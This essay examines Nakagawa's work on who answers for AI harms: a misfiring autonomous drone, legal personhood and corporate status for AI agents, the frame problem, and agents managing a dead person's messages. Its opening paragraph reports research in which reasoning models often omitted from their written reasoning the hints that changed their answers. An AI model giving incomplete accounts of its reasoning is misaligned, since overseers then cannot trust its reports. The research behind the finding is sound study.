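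Systems that write out their reasoning have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are now old, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which gives little reason for more confidence.

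Nakao (2025) argues in *Accountability of Generative AI* that even experts struggle to trace why generative AI systems produce what they do. Nakao agrees with Nakagawa that transparency can help but doesn't make anyone accountable by itself, and proposes treating the technology with precaution.

Nakagawa's idea of showing past cases is more promising, because a tester can compare results with known answers without understanding the system. But the company shouldn't choose the cases. If a bank shows only loans that its software judged correctly, the record is no better than a fairwashed explanation.

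### Who answers for the drone?

Nakagawa tests responsibility on an autonomous drone that attacks a non-combatant by mistake. The March 2019 slides list six candidates:

1. The developers of the AI packages, such as a programming language or machine-learning software.
2. The person or organisation that combined those packages into the drone's AI system.
3. The defence ministry or similar body that set the specifications and ordered the weapon.
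4. The military leaders who decided to use it in combat, or the unit that did so.
5. The government that created and runs the military.
6. The citizens who elected the government.

Nakagawa doesn't rank them. He also leaves out the suppliers of training data, although he includes them for ordinary products and the images they supply may determine what the drone treats as a fighter.

Suppose the drone kills a farmer because its software mistakes the pipe on his shoulder for a rocket launcher. Disclosure could show that the training images included no farmers with pipes, and that the ministry had ordered a system that fires without human approval. That would strengthen the case against the drone's developer and the ministry, and largely clear the author of a general-purpose software package, who could not have known about either. Disclosure wouldn't settle whether the unit should have used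 the drone near farms. An army may also refuse to disclose anything. The slides repeat a warning from IEEE EAD that armies tend to use autonomous weapons secretly, in ways that hide whose they are.

A law could make the commander who launches a drone responsible in advance for what it does. This would give commanders a strong reason to be careful. But punishing a commander for a war crime generally requires proof of intent or something close to it, and a commander who launched a drone that had passed all its tests may have had neither. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, which settles responsibility between states but doesn't identify the person who made the bad decision.

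The farmer's family can receive compensation without any of this being settled. In August 2021 an American drone operated by people killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's. The Pentagon admitted the mistake, investigated it and offered the family payments, but punished nobody. If an autonomous drone made such a strike, investigators would have no crew to question about the decision to fire.

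Citizens are the oddest candidates for blame. They pay the compensation through their taxes, and in a democracy they can vote out a government that uses such weapons. But by Kutsuma's definition they delegated the task, so the government owes them an explanation, and they can hardly share the blame for a drone it never told them about.

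## How did his view of responsibility develop after the book?

In March 2019, Nakagawa listed who might be responsible when a drone attacks the wrong person, and he included only people and organisations. From 2020 he also asked whether an AI agent, software that acts on somebody's behalf, could have its own legal standing. He developed this idea in papers, slides and project reports. The publication list in the PATH-AI project's final report, which runs to early 2023, includes no book of his own about it.

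The question of legal personhood for AI already appears in his survey of ethics guidelines. Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law, which lets companies as well as people own property, sign contracts and be sued. Of the nine guidelines in the survey's table, only the two editions of IEEE EAD discuss giving AI any such status. Most of the others treat AI as a tool or ignore the question. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's code is ambiguous because its rules for a future AI include obeying the law, which Nakagawa thinks a reader could take as recognising AI as a person.

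Version 2 of IEEE EAD said it was too early to give AI a legal status like a human's, and suggested first considering the more limited statuses of animals, employees and companies. The 2019 edition gave a practical reason for going further. If AI is only a tool, someone has to trace responsibility for an accident through a long chain, from the makers of the software tools to the operator, and the result can differ from country to country. A status like a company's might give victims a single party to claim against, so that fewer give up.

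Nakagawa also mentions that if self-driving cars became as safe as trains and planes, society could put finding the cause of an accident ahead of blaming someone for it. Air travel already does this and still compensates passengers, without making the aeroplane a legal person. Investigators look for the cause, while an international treaty requires the airline to pay injured passengers largely regardless of fault.

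### Can software be a legal person?

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in a 1992 article whether an AI could be a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. Nakagawa retold Solum's argument in March 2021, in slides for a Cabinet Office council. At first, a program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. Then it becomes a better investor than the trustee, who has to follow its advice. Finally, the human has nothing left to do, and Solum thinks the law should let the program be the trustee.

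One objection is that a program can't compensate anyone for its mistakes. Solum answers that it could carry insurance. Insurers don't cover deliberate wrongdoing, but he thinks engineers could design the program to avoid it.

Other critics say that an AI lacks something, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will. Solum replies that nobody can look inside another mind, so people judge each other's minds by behaviour. If an AI consistently behaved as though it had these qualities, critics would have no firm ground for denying that it had them. It also doesn't matter that an AI feels no pain when punished, since criminal law already punishes companies, which feel none either.

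Nakagawa thinks Solum largely refuted his opponents, but the comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. A fine on a company costs its shareholders money, and they can replace the managers. A fine on an AI changes nothing unless somebody who can alter the software loses money too.

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that whether an AI is a legal person is a decision for lawmakers to make on practical grounds, not a fact to discover. One problem they discuss is when an agent's knowledge counts as its owner's. Suppose an AI agent selling a used car learns that the brakes are faulty, but the agent's owner never reads its records. If the agent is a tool, the law can treat whatever it knows as known to the owner. In a poster on his team's work, Nakagawa (2025) calls this assumption doubtful for complex AI.

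Contract law may not have to treat AI as a legal person. Nakagawa cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for American state laws, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. The contract then binds the people using the programs.

In 2021 he concluded that it was best to shelve the debate about human-like personhood and more realistic to give agents some kind of corporate status. Satoshi Narihara's group within PATH-AI drew a distinction that supports this view. A person's autonomy has value in itself, while an AI's is a means to goals that people gave it. A legislature could therefore withdraw an agent's status when it stopped being useful, but could never withdraw a person's.

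### The frame problem

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, was more cautious in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). By Nakagawa's account, Pagallo accepted part of the case for personhood but thought personhood alone wouldn't solve the social problems. He also proposed building agents so that they don't act unlawfully.

In his project report for the year to March 2021, Nakagawa objects that this would be very hard, because the agent would have to pick out the relevant facts from complicated, constantly changing surroundings. He equates this with solving the frame problem, a classic difficulty in AI. A program can't examine every available fact, so it needs a way to judge which ones it can safely ignore.

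Suppose a user tells an agent to sell a spare concert ticket for as much as possible. Since 2019 it has been a crime in Japan to resell certain tickets above their original price as a business. The agent has to notice the resale terms in the small print, the original price, and the user's nine earlier sales, which may make the reselling count as a business. It can ignore the name of the band. Each of these facts is easy to check, but nobody has told the agent which ones matter.

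The agents of 2026 considerably weaken Nakagawa's objection. *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* (Sorting Out the Issues in Putting AI Agents to Practical Use; Matsushita, 2026) describes agents that receive a goal, plan the steps and use other software to sort email, arrange meetings, search the web and complete purchases. They couldn't do this unless they could usually pick out what matters. In March 2023, Masako Ota of Toyo University had already asked, in slides on AI's responsibility, whether ChatGPT had partly overcome the frame problem, since conversation depends on understanding context.

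Obeying the law most of the time may still not be good enough. If an agent misses the relevant fact in one sale out of a hundred and a million people each use it for one sale, it misses the fact ten thousand times.

But Nakagawa sets the standard too high. Developers can forbid the agent to sell any ticket above its original price. The agent then needs to compare only two prices, though it will refuse some lawful sales. People don't solve the frame problem before they go to work either. Negligence law requires them to take reasonable care, and it could require the same of whoever builds or runs an agent.

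### Letting people fill the gaps

Nakagawa puts more hope in an idea from a 2007 lecture by the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner, who drew on the French sociologist Bruno Latour. People and AI agents would complement each other in a network, with agents contributing fast calculation and web searches and people contributing common sense and free will. Teubner compares this with a company, which can negotiate because managers act for it. In a May 2021 report, *AIエージェントの法的位置づけの言説の経緯* (How the Debate on the Legal Position of AI Agents Developed), Nakagawa proposes partly autonomous agents on this basis. He hopes that experience with such networks will gradually show what legal status agents need.

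Learning from use is sensible, but the network doesn't avoid the frame problem. The agent selling the ticket will ask its user for help only if it detects a possible legal question. People also need time to answer, so the network suits ticket sales much better than share trading. In the final report, Nakagawa criticises the EU's plans for human monitoring because people often can't step in when a system works in microseconds.

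### A dead person's messages

Nakagawa applies these ideas mainly to his personal AI agent, which would learn from a person's past decisions the conditions under which they share data. When a company asks for data, the agent compares the proposed use and the service offered with these conditions. If they match, it can hand over the data. Otherwise, it might look for a similar service elsewhere or negotiate a compromise.

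The conditions remain after the person dies, so the agent could also manage their digital legacy. RIKEN AIP (2020) gave social media logs and online bank accounts as examples when it announced a seminar by Nakagawa on the subject. He also wants the agent to help people with dementia who can no longer manage their data. He imagines the agent's role before birth as an electronic version of the handbook in which Japanese mothers record pregnancy and early childhood.

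Suppose a retired teacher dies and leaves ten years of messages. Her son wants to read them, partly to find out whether she had savings he doesn't know about. In some of the messages, a friend who is still alive writes about having cancer.

The agent would first look for anything of financial value, such as a mention of a bank account, and show it to the son. It would also have to hide the friend's messages. Nakagawa warns that letting even an heir read a living person's private information may create a legal problem, because this can count as disclosing it to a third party. He suggests blacking out names, or whole sentences that contain them.

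According to Nakagawa, software at the time recognised names with nearly 70 to 90% precision and recall (recall is the share of names it finds). If the teacher's messages name living people 1,000 times, 90% recall leaves 100 of those mentions visible. Better software would find more of them, but the son might recognise the friend from the rest of the conversation. The agent also has to find out which people are still alive.

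For the other messages, the agent would rely on the teacher's conditions. Her past decisions are a poor guide, because her refusal to show messages to a shopping company is weak evidence of what she wanted her son to see after her death. Nakagawa recommends that people state their wishes explicitly. He would let them do this gradually, as they use the agent, since few would fill in a long form about their own death.

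Software can't legally act as the teacher's representative, so he offers two arrangements:

- **The agent as trustee.** While alive, the teacher entrusts her data to the agent and appoints a lawyer to supervise it. After her death, the agent decides which messages the son may see, and the lawyer checks that it follows her conditions. Nakagawa leaves open whether Japanese law allows software to be a trustee even under supervision.
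- **The agent as the supervisor's tool.** The lawyer is in charge and uses the agent to sort the messages and suggest what to hide. The lawyer makes the decisions and answers for mistakes. Nakagawa thinks this is already possible under current law.

The tool arrangement is the better starting point, because the friend would know whom to hold responsible if the son learned about her illness. But the lawyer would have to either read many private messages or approve the agent's suggestions unread, which would make the supervision a formality. If the agent acted as trustee, it could keep most of the messages private from all humans, which may be what the teacher wanted.

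The son may also try to cancel the arrangement. He inherits his mother's position as the client, and under Japan's Civil Code a client can normally end such a contract without giving a reason. Contracts for carrying out someone's wishes after death therefore include a clause waiving this right. Nakagawa cites court rulings from 1992 and 2009 to argue that heirs can't cancel at will, except in special circumstances that the courts haven't fully defined.

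Somebody must also pay to keep the agent running. Because it can't own money, relatives would have to manage a deposit for it and might spend the money on something else. The son could control the funds of the software that keeps him from reading the messages. Nakagawa therefore prefers a trust with a human administrator.

### Agents with money of their own

An agent that could own property would need no deposit from the relatives, and Nakagawa's later work moves toward such agents. In a February 2024 report, he observed that agents with more autonomy won't always do what their users intended. He saw corporate status for them as one way to clarify the legal position of their acts.

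In the conference paper *The historical background of the legal positioning of AI agents*, Nakagawa (2025) turned to American agency law, which governs people who act for others. He used the Third Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of that law, to examine which of an agent's acts AI could perform. He compared a tool AI that strictly follows instructions with an autonomous AI that acts independently within them. He aimed to help people decide what to delegate.

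In his March 2025 poster, Nakagawa gives autonomous AIs their own assets and corporate status. Such an AI can interpret a vague order and adapt to circumstances, and it pays for any harm it causes, up to the value of its assets. With a tool AI, the user is legally responsible, though the provider may be too. Nakagawa argues that only an AI with property can be a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act loyally for another. This makes some sense, since a party with no property can't compensate anyone for disloyalty.

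He also wants an agent to recognise when it may be about to exceed its authority, and to check with the user. An agent with vague instructions will have to ask constantly, so designers need to balance detailed instructions against interruptions. Recognising when to check requires the same judgement of relevance that he considered too difficult when Pagallo proposed law-abiding agents.

By then the subject was reaching a wider public. On 16 June 2025 the *Nikkei*, Japan's leading business newspaper, published an interview with Nakagawa about whether AI can have legal personality (RIKEN AIP, 2025). In September he told the paper, for a feature about AI that judges employees more fairly than a human boss, that discussing AI's legal status was becoming increasingly important (RIKEN AIP, 2025). That December he published a research note on legal personality and a chapter on it in Kurihara's *AI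 Ethics*.

In a March poster, Nakagawa (2026) adds an insured tool between the plain tool and the corporate AI. The user pays the premium and chooses how much of a loss to bear. Suppose someone asks for a cheap hotel near the station, and the agent books a non-refundable bed in a shared room. The insurance might cover the loss, but Nakagawa warns that it would be hard to establish whether the request was too vague or the software misunderstood it.

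A corporate AI would pay from its own assets, which he expects to be quicker. More assets would make it more creditworthy, so people could allow it to do more. He also argues that people already trust AI's output at least as much as other people's. In one survey he cites, 53,314 online news readers in 26 countries rated automatic selection of articles, based on what they or their friends had read before, about as highly as selection by editors. That is evidence of equal trust at most, and a badly chosen article does the reader very little harm compared with a badly chosen contract.

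The limit on what a corporate AI pays is a more serious problem. If an agent with assets of one million yen causes ten million yen of damage, the victim loses nine million unless someone else is also liable. A business could deliberately give its riskiest work to agents with almost no money. Nakagawa recognised part of this problem in his 2021 slides, where he noted that liability might not reach an agent's owner or operator. A legislature could require every corporate AI to carry enough insurance, but requiring the same insurance for an AI that is legally a tool would protect victims just as well without creating a new kind of legal person.

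In April 2026, Japan's economy ministry (METI) published a guide to civil liability for harm involving AI. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the guide shows how existing law, mainly the rules on compensation for wrongful harm, could apply to developers, providers and users. Its chapter on AI that people may rely on or that may replace them includes a supplementary discussion of AI agents.
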